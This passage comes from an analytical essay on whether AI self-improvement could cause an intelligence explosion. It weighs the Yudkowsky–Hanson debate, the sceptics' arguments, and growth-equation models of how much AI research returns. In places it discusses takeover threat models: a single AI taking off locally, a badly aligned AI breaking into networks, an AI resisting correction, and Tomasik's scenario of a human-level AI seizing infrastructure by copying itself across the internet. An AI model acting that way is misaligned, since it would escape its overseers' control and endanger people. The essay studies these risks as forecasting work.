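Yudkowsky also thought AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. Two AIs might see their first apple at the same moment, but each would form its own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it. Even if they ran the same program, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. AIs with different designs would have still more trouble, and an improvement to one AI's code might be useless to another. In 2008 programmers hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI, because it was easier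 to let the program learn from raw examples. He therefore expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI.

Hanson answered that this variety was typical of a young technology. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. But an industry usually settles on a few standards, and people who stick with unusual ones fall behind. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have strong reasons to do so.

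Yudkowsky also replied that even if the AIs shared everything and advanced together, people could not install the improvements in their own brains. He compared humanity to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. An evenly matched group of AIs might leave people as far behind as a single AI would, so Hanson's argument against a local takeoff makes people safe only if his argument about law also works.

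### The dispute in 2026

The AI industry has since tested several of these predictions. Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky was right that developers can't simply move a piece of learned knowledge from one network to a differently built one, but they have found a way around this by training one model on text written by another.

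Hanson did worse on how AI would learn. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but large language models come from something very close to that. Like Lenat, though, he was right that an AI would need a large amount of existing human knowledge. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would develop as a population of specialists, each matching people only in its own field. He thought humanlike work in one difficult field required a whole mind, and today's strongest models are indeed generalists.

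No company has a decisive lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and anyone can download open-weight models that are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put that lag at about three months on average in October 2025. Such comparisons cover only released models. The companies have stronger unreleased ones, so outsiders can't say exactly how many months separate the leaders.

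How much a few months' lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If two projects follow the same path three months apart, the first is 19 per cent more capable when ability doubles every year, eight times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable when it doubles every week. The close race of 2026 supports Hanson as long as progress continues at roughly its present pace, but during a takeoff the same gap in time could become an overwhelming lead in capability.

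METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code does not mean proportionately more progress. Even so, a laboratory whose own AI does much of its research produces far more of the progress it uses than Engelbart's team did.

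Competitors can learn from what a model writes once a company sells access to it, but the company can still keep secret how it will build the next one. That is the knowledge a leader would most need to protect for a local takeoff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

No AI laboratory is close to self-sufficient, because all of them need outside chip factories, power stations and investors. Hanson argued in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", that futurists habitually underestimate this kind of dependence because they picture the future as a small, independent tribe. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a typical computer did its own hard calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised machines, but people who use a large language model over the internet now rely on such machines. A government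 or supplier that noticed a runaway project in time could try to stop it by cutting off something it depends on.

### Whether the improvements run out

Hanson takes very fast growth seriously but disputes where it will happen. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth itself in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that self-improvement will accelerate for a long period, and that defenders of this claim have not given the strong evidence it needs.

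One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by employing many times more researchers than it had in the early 1970s. The same problem could stop a takeoff. Suppose each improvement makes an AI 5 per cent more capable, but the next one takes 10 per cent more work. After 50 improvements the AI is more than eleven times as capable, yet it needs ten times as long to make the next improvement as it did to make the first.

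If the two percentages are swapped, the next improvement takes a tenth as long as the first. A skeptic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. A company can also copy an AI researcher as many times as its hardware allows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the resulting feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

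Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a project consists of nine weeks of thinking and one week of running an experiment, an AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs a week, so the project can go at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to a takeoff in hours but a weaker one to a takeoff over a year or two, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. A better researcher may also need fewer experiments. According to Mowshowitz, METR has observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though some bottlenecks may appear only when the rest of the work is much faster.

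Physical limits are the least convincing part of Thorstad's case. Transistors cannot shrink forever, and larger data centres need more power, so growth must eventually stop, but a takeoff doesn't have to last forever. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar argument using the example of an invasive species, which spreads until it has covered all the available territory, by which time the species it has displaced are gone. Physical limits would prevent a takeoff only if AI reached them near the human level, and nobody has shown that it would. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if better software were not enough to keep the process going, AI could also improve chip design and production, although this would take longer.

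Thorstad's remaining argument is that even exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, with chess as the standard example. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, models similarly diminishing returns in machine design. If the rate of improvement grew only as the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. Between time 1,000 and time 1,000,000, intelligence would grow about 2,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold under linear growth.

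The calculation is right, but chess ratings are a poor guide to how much intelligence has increased. A lead of 400 rating points means a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a lead of 800 about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Nobody knows whether ratings or odds are the right scale for the ability to design better AI.

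*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) identifies testing time as a more practical obstacle. To confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better, a programmer has to run more than 10,000 games, which takes about a day on a home computer. A self-improving AI would also have to test its new versions, and the tests would take longer as it became more complex. If every test took a day, a 1 per cent improvement per day would still double the AI's performance in ten weeks. But explosive growth becomes much less likely if each test takes longer than the one before.

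In the same paper, Turchin and Denkenberger also reply to the whole argument from diminishing returns. They divide what an AI can improve, including its hardware, learning and code, into about 30 parts. The returns diminish in each part, but the gains may multiply. If 30 independent parts each improved by just 10 per cent, the system would be 17 times better. They conclude that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursive self-improvement.

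### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that the usual picture of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He says a mind is always adapted to a particular body and kind of environment. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and most people with extremely high IQs never do anything extraordinary. Most of what people can do comes from their civilisation, including its language, books and tools. Chollet concludes that nobody can make a mind much more powerful just by improving the brain.

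Chollet then argues that civilisation is the real self-improving system and has not exploded. Scientists use earlier results to do more science, and their number has grown exponentially. Yet he judges that the rate of important discoveries has been roughly steady, because each field gets harder and large groups are harder to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks that humans are far more general than other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people learned to build both, and then went to the Moon, which is nothing like where their brains evolved. The small differences between human brains may matter little compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and an AI might differ from us by more than a chimpanzee does.

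Language models have weakened Chollet's argument in another way. If civilisation is the source of most ability, a system that trains on a large part of its writing can acquire much of that ability without a childhood or a human body. A laboratory could also run a vast number of AI researchers that share tools and results, giving them something like a civilisation of their own. Chollet still has a strong case against a single brilliant AI making runaway progress in isolation. When an AI can't get the information it needs from text or simulation, it has to act in the world, and it can learn no faster than the results arrive.

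### The strength of today's loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist known for early and accurate predictions about cheap solar power, applies these doubts to current AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects incredibly rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates from the best current data that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

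If Naam's measure is equivalent to the multiplication factor k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2. The feedback would then add only 11 to 25 per cent to each improvement that people make. Naam also thinks that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On this view, a company could automate more of its research every year without causing an intelligence explosion.

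METR's report came out about six weeks after Naam's essay and is the best evidence against it. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, whereas METR found that progress at one leading company had roughly doubled in speed and saw no strong diminishing returns. Both findings could be true, because AI could double the speed of research and still need constant additions of people, chips and money to sustain that pace. METR's range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

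Naam's estimate also describes the feedback loop only as it is now. A nuclear pile with k at 0.2 is safe while nobody adds uranium, but laboratories are trying to strengthen the feedback in AI as fast as they can. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion first. If Smith is right, Naam's argument means there is more time to prepare, but AI will still need safe values.

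### People and organisations as the slow part

Even a very capable AI needs people to use what it produces, and they may be slow to do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will be transformed only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming runaway agents.

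In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues think defenders of the status quo often end their analysis there. They ask whether regulators could speed up trials, such as by letting developers do more testing in computer simulations.

They also doubt that AI research is as close to full automation as many forecasts suggest. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's results on those tasks and its results on open-ended work. In their first experiments, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. That result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the experiments as the models improve.

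Their argument about organisations explains well why an invention takes time to have effects. It applies less to a takeoff inside an AI laboratory, which can use a new research tool as soon as it works, without a regulator's approval. Capabilities could therefore advance quickly while hospitals and ministries changed slowly. An AI with bad goals would not wait for permission either. The kind of rules that delay a new drug will not slow such an AI when it breaks into a computer network, though the people who run the network might if they have prepared for it.

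### Who would have to be friendly

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the makers of the first AI to take off have to give it Friendly values before it starts. Hanson's scenario spreads the responsibility more widely. Each AI has to respect other people's property, or at least fear the consequences of not doing so, while its developers and insurers watch for trouble and the courts enforce the rules. Hanson asked Yudkowsky why people could not test AIs as they developed through near-human levels and slow them down when necessary. Yudkowsky did not trust such tests because the AI's circumstances would change as it grew more powerful.

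In Hanson's scenario, people would have more chances to correct a mistake, because one faulty AI would still face many others. But his growth rates would leave human institutions little time to respond. If the economy kept doubling every month, it would be nearly 17 million times as large by the end of a two-year lawsuit. Courts and regulators would have to work at machine speed, so people would depend on AIs to enforce the laws protecting them from AIs.

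If Thorstad, Chollet or Naam is right, developers probably have years or decades to find faults, study them and correct the next model. Much of AI safety would then resemble the safety of other powerful technologies. This holds only if progress slows before AI can resist correction. Tomasik thinks that an AI of human-level intelligence might be able to take control of human infrastructure without going FOOM first, if it could spread copies of itself over the internet.

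Kapoor and colleagues think highly capable models will continue to be widely available, and they don't expect anyone to make every AI friendly. They therefore treat alignment as one defence among many and consider society's resilience the most neglected. A hospital or power company, for instance, would prepare to withstand an attack by an AI that somebody else had built badly or deliberately misused. This approach gives institutions time to learn from failures, provided society can survive them. It also has to allow for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, because people who have downloaded an old version can keep running it after the developer corrects the next one.

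## How strong the returns must be for growth to explode

Thorstad expects the difficulty of finding improvements to grow faster than an AI's ability to find them, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. In mathematical models of growth, much of this disagreement is about the size of one number. The same models can be used to calculate how long a takeoff would last for a given value.

### The growth exponent

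The simplest equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which ability grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace (unrelated to the k of the uranium pile). The growth exponent r measures the returns to intelligence. When ability doubles, the speed of growth is multiplied by 2^r, so it stays the same at r = 0, doubles at r = 1 and quadruples at r = 2.

To double a second time, the AI has to gain twice as much ability as it did the first time, at 2^r times the speed. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are these:

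| r | First four doublings, in months | Time to reach 256 times the ability | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 255 years | linear |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 36 years | quadratic |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8 years | exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.2 years | hyperbolic |

At r = 1.5 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41, months. Ability grows without limit as that date approaches, which mathematicians call a singularity. In this equation it happens whenever r is above 1. When r is below 1, ability never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

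Yudkowsky argued that only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would produce a moderate pace. He was right that r is unlikely to be exactly 1, but values near 1 also produce a moderate pace. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a thousandfold increase in ability takes about 14 years at r = 0.9, 10 years at r = 1 and 7.5 years at r = 1.1. At r = 1.1 the singularity is 15 years away, and each doubling takes at least a month until ability has grown nearly 70-billion-fold. The AI might well reach a physical limit before then.

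Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", of which infinite progress in a finite time is the one that few people, if any, find plausible. He argues that an equation with a singularity can still describe growth well until some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The world's population has not followed the curve since about 1970.

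### Solomonoff and Moravec

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, applied such an equation to AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting AIs as members. Once the AIs matched the human members, the next doubling would take two years.

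The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He supposes that AIs do all the research and run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This is the growth equation with r = 2.

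Solomonoff's own equations also include money. If a year's spending by the AI builders would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price of computing, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He still thought the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in one year.

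The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) has computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total speed. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed, but decided this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If total speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both faster and more numerous, there is a singularity, which surprised him. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that any exponent above 1 is enough, though an exponent of 1.01 puts the singularity ten times as far away as an exponent of 1.1.

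On the Extropians list, Hal Finney, a programmer, objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power. He argued that returns would diminish, and that coordinating more and more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Another subscriber complained that such equations reinvented fifty years of research on economic growth.

### What the exponent consists of

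Economists had in fact put numbers on both of Finney's objections. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that many recent models of AI research use:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

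With a fixed human workforce and any β above 0, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AIs do all the research. Let C be the computing power they run on and A the efficiency of their software, so that L = CA. Then:

1. Replacing L with CA gives dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β).
2. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. If C is constant, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β.

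At fixed compute, growth therefore explodes when λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3. If ideas get harder to find more quickly and β = 0.9, r is 0.8.

The earlier example, in which each improvement makes an AI 5 per cent more capable but the next takes 10 per cent more work, corresponds to an r of about 0.05. Swapping the two percentages raises r to about 1.5, so a modest change in either rate can completely change the outcome.

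Some papers, such as the one by Li and colleagues, use r for the ratio λ/β instead. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles, after allowing for duplicated work, when the total research done so far doubles. The ratio and the growth exponent cross 1 at the same point, but they are different quantities. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the ratio is 3, while the growth exponent is only 1.4.

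Compute need not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback: research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. This feedback makes explosive growth easier to reach. Suppose, for example, that compute grows as the square root of A. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, r rises from 0.8 to 1.15, and growth that would have slowed becomes explosive. But chip factories take time to build, so this extra feedback would be slower than improvements in software.

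Developers can also weaken the feedback deliberately. Li and colleagues consider a laboratory that diverts some of its AI researchers to safety or other useful work. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. With their illustrative values, diverting half makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. But if the share rises with the AIs' ability, to 47 per cent at ten times today's level and 85 per cent at a thousand times, growth becomes exponential and there is no singularity.

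### More copies are not better researchers

The step L = CA makes sense only if A is efficiency. When A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they are no cleverer. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses this kind of model, with fixed compute and cognitive labour proportional to the level of the software. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says nobody has yet modelled a true intelligence explosion this way. He thinks the efficiency model gives something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

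That is reasonable if the AIs can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers the period before they can. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more work on the tasks it can already do.

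The tasks that AI cannot do then limit the whole project. With Tadepalli's estimate of how easily one task can replace another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold. If the AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Expanding the range of tasks AI can do isn't enough on its own either, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. In this model, growth explodes only if the number of copies and the range of tasks both increase fast enough, and faster growth in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

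### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, a case that the equation dA/dt = kA^r doesn't include. If ability grows at a speed f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity when that integral is finite.

For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite. An AI that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. Its ability grows much faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Moravec had found the same kind of growth in 2003, and also that if the logarithm is squared, ability again becomes infinite in finite time.

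Growth of this form could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries. Sandberg recounts a similar argument by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which a network serves n people and its value to each grows with the logarithm of n. But a slight increase in duplicated work or in the difficulty of finding ideas would slow the growth to an ordinary exponential or less. Ord treats this case as more than a curiosity only because he also considers the time each improvement takes.

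### Improvement in rounds

In a differential equation, every gain starts helping immediately. In practice AI improves in rounds: researchers, human or artificial, have an idea, test it, train a model and put the model to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to audio feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but a training run can last for months.

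If an AI's ability A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. If the AI instead adds A² to its ability once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, so improvement in rounds of fixed length can't produce a singularity, however large the gains.

A singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and both have to hold:

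- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on are all over within one year.
- **The gains add up without limit.** They may even shrink from round to round, as long as ability eventually passes every level.

Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, since its rounds last two years, one year, half a year and so on. But if the rounds last 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, their total length is infinite and there is no singularity, however fast the gains grow.

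The theorem is correct, but the second series is hardly reassuring, because it contains more than 12,000 rounds in its first ten years. An AI that gained 1 per cent in each round would have surpassed people long before it mattered whether the series had a finite or infinite sum.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation in which a discovery helps with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, provided no other feedback acts immediately. With a delay of three months and their illustrative values, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If ability had grown a hundredfold by some date, its total growth would be 10,000-fold about six months later.

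### When the rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but he expects such quick changes to run out unless the model itself improves. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades.

In the example with r = 1.5, suppose that every round doubles ability but none can take less than a month. The first eight rounds take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so after about 38 months the AI has 256 times its original ability. Without the minimum, the ninth round would take three weeks. Instead it takes a month, as does every later round, so growth is exponential from then on. At month 41, when the original equation reaches infinity, ability is 1,024 times its starting level, and shortly after month 50 it passes a million times that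 level.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, the rounds shorten and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally ability levels off, possibly at the limit of what any mind can do, though a shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks could stop it at a much lower level.

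The third phase depends on each round multiplying ability by about the same factor. A minimum generation time limits only how often the AI improves, so growth would continue to speed up if later rounds brought larger percentage gains.

### What counts as twice as intelligent

All these calculations treat ability as a number. That is reasonable for efficiency, because doubling it means getting twice as much work from the same chips, but intelligence has no agreed unit. As the chess example showed, a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. More generally, if A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The value of r therefore depends on the scale used to measure ability, and a claim that returns are "diminishing" means little without a stated scale.

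Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale of measurement. If a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date. Ord points out that this fails when one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose an AI makes a mistake once every 100 hours on average, then once every 10,000 hours, and finally never. The time between mistakes has become infinite, but reliability has only risen to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, behaves in much the same way. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, not infinite intelligence.

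Even with a good measure, a stretch of data cannot show whether growth will reach a singularity. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is faster than exponential, but it never reaches a singularity if the pattern continues. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

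Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to recognise an explosion even if its form were known. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and the observer knows the starting pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. If each one doubles ability, the explosion takes 19 months on average, and between 10 and 32 months in nine cases out of ten. The observer needs nine improvements to distinguish it from steady growth with a 5 per cent chance of error. These take about 17 months, which leaves less than two months. If the improvements are only 1 per cent each, the observer can tell after about seven months, with ten months still to go.

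### FOOM without a singularity

FOOM has to be fast on a human timescale, but it doesn't need a singularity. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up of research would bring many of the same dangers.

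The constant k can therefore matter as much as r. GovAI estimates that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Suppose a laboratory suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers and λ is 0.5. If experiments don't slow the work, its research becomes about 32 times as fast, and a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes less than 12 days. If r is only 0.9, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still increases a thousandfold in just over five months. Without the initial jump, growth with r = 1.1 would take seven and a half years to achieve the same increase, although only growth with r = 1.1 is explosive in the mathematical sense.

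## What history and recent measurements say about the returns

The value of r has to come from observation, and nobody has yet observed a machine that improves itself without human help. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore considered what indirect evidence could show, and described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that spends w units of work on improving itself gets back only about log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 units. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", growth stays roughly exponential because most of the improvement still comes from the whole world economy. In an explosion, the AI reinvests its gains directly in its own hardware and algorithms, and its growth no longer follows the human pattern.

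### Brains, chess and chips

Evolution is Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle. Our ancestors' brains roughly doubled in volume between *Australopithecus*, about four million years ago, and *Homo erectus*, about two million years ago. They grew by about another 50% before *Homo sapiens* appeared some 300,000 years ago. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much searching as the last, the later step should have taken far longer, but it took slightly less time. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

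However, years are a poor measure of how strong selection was. Tools and language may have made intelligence more useful to our ancestors, which would have strengthened selection for it and could hide a large rise in difficulty. Much of the gain in ability may also have come from culture, since people with brains much like ours lived as foragers for most of the last 300,000 years. Our history is also a biased sample, because only a species whose ancestors kept gaining intelligence could study it. The evidence still makes a natural barrier just at the human level unlikely, because blind selection reached that level without obvious difficulty. It doesn't give a value for r, since evolution's search method didn't improve as brains did.

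Chess is the usual example on the other side. Programs have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate, but each equal gain in rating multiplies a player's odds by the same factor. Suppose that doubling a computer's speed adds 60 points. Ten doublings make it 1,024 times as fast and 600 points stronger, which improves its odds against a fixed opponent about 32-fold. Returns diminish in this example, though far less severely than in the fizzle. Chess programs also went from beating amateurs to beating the world champion without an obvious pause near the human level. But chess programs do not write better chess programs, so their ratings mostly show the effect of extra hardware.

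Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, shows how much progress research can produce. Sceptics point to the rising effort required, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that each doubling had come to require about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Yet an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been doing the research, that would have been more than enough for growth to accelerate. But new chips also need new factories, which have become very expensive and take years to build, and cleverer engineers would not remove that delay.

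In Yudkowsky's 2013 account of Fermi's pile, Fermi could control the reaction because it depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came late, from fragments of atoms that had already split. k was 1.0006 with these neutrons but 0.9946 without them, so the reaction would have died out on the prompt neutrons alone. Because it needed the late ones, it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

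Better software is like the prompt neutrons, because a laboratory can use it almost at once. New chips, and the revenue that pays for them, arrive late. AI could therefore speed up research without the speed-up compounding, which would require each gain to bring the next one sooner. The claim that the speed-up would compound even if the laboratory never received another chip is stronger still.

### Counting doublings

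Economists test the claim about fixed chips by estimating the ratio λ/β from the growth equations. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's 2025 paper on a software intelligence explosion. They compared how fast software efficiency and research inputs grew, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4.

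Language models show how the calculation works and how uncertain its result is. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8.4 months. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have recently doubled about every 9.7 months. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a return of about 1.15. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the return could be from 0.7 to 2.1 even if the staff figures are exact. The two rates were also measured over periods that overlap only slightly.

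Tadepalli compares several published estimates. Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess software, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | doubling times and research inputs | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
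| Erdil and colleagues | chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above one, which favours an explosion more than the sceptics' general argument about diminishing returns would suggest. But most of the ranges include values both above and below one. All the estimates also come from a period when researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress depended on that growth, the estimates overstate what research could achieve without it.

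The overstatement could be very large. In a study Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and a factor of only about 2.6 was independent of scale. Assuming the same growth in research staff, a 2.6-fold gain implies a return of about 0.1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a laboratory that already has huge computers, since it could keep finding improvements that work at its present scale. Still, the result shows that past efficiency gains may be a poor guide to progress on fixed chips.

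### Why efficiency is the likelier bottleneck

Tadepalli's own estimate keeps efficiency and capability apart, and growth accelerates on fixed chips only if the returns on both are above one.

Efficiency returns measure how many times output per unit of computing power doubles each time total research doubles. Computing power here means the power used to run the AI researchers, not to train them. Tadepalli combines four sources, giving priority to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

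Tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on what even unlimited AI labour could achieve. Capability returns are the number of times that ceiling doubles for each doubling of total research. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the second figure from METR's time horizons, as follows:

1. METR has timed skilled people on 96 software and research tasks. The spread of times suggests how much research work consists of tasks of each length.
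2. The length of task that AI completes half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
3. Each doubling brings about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach.
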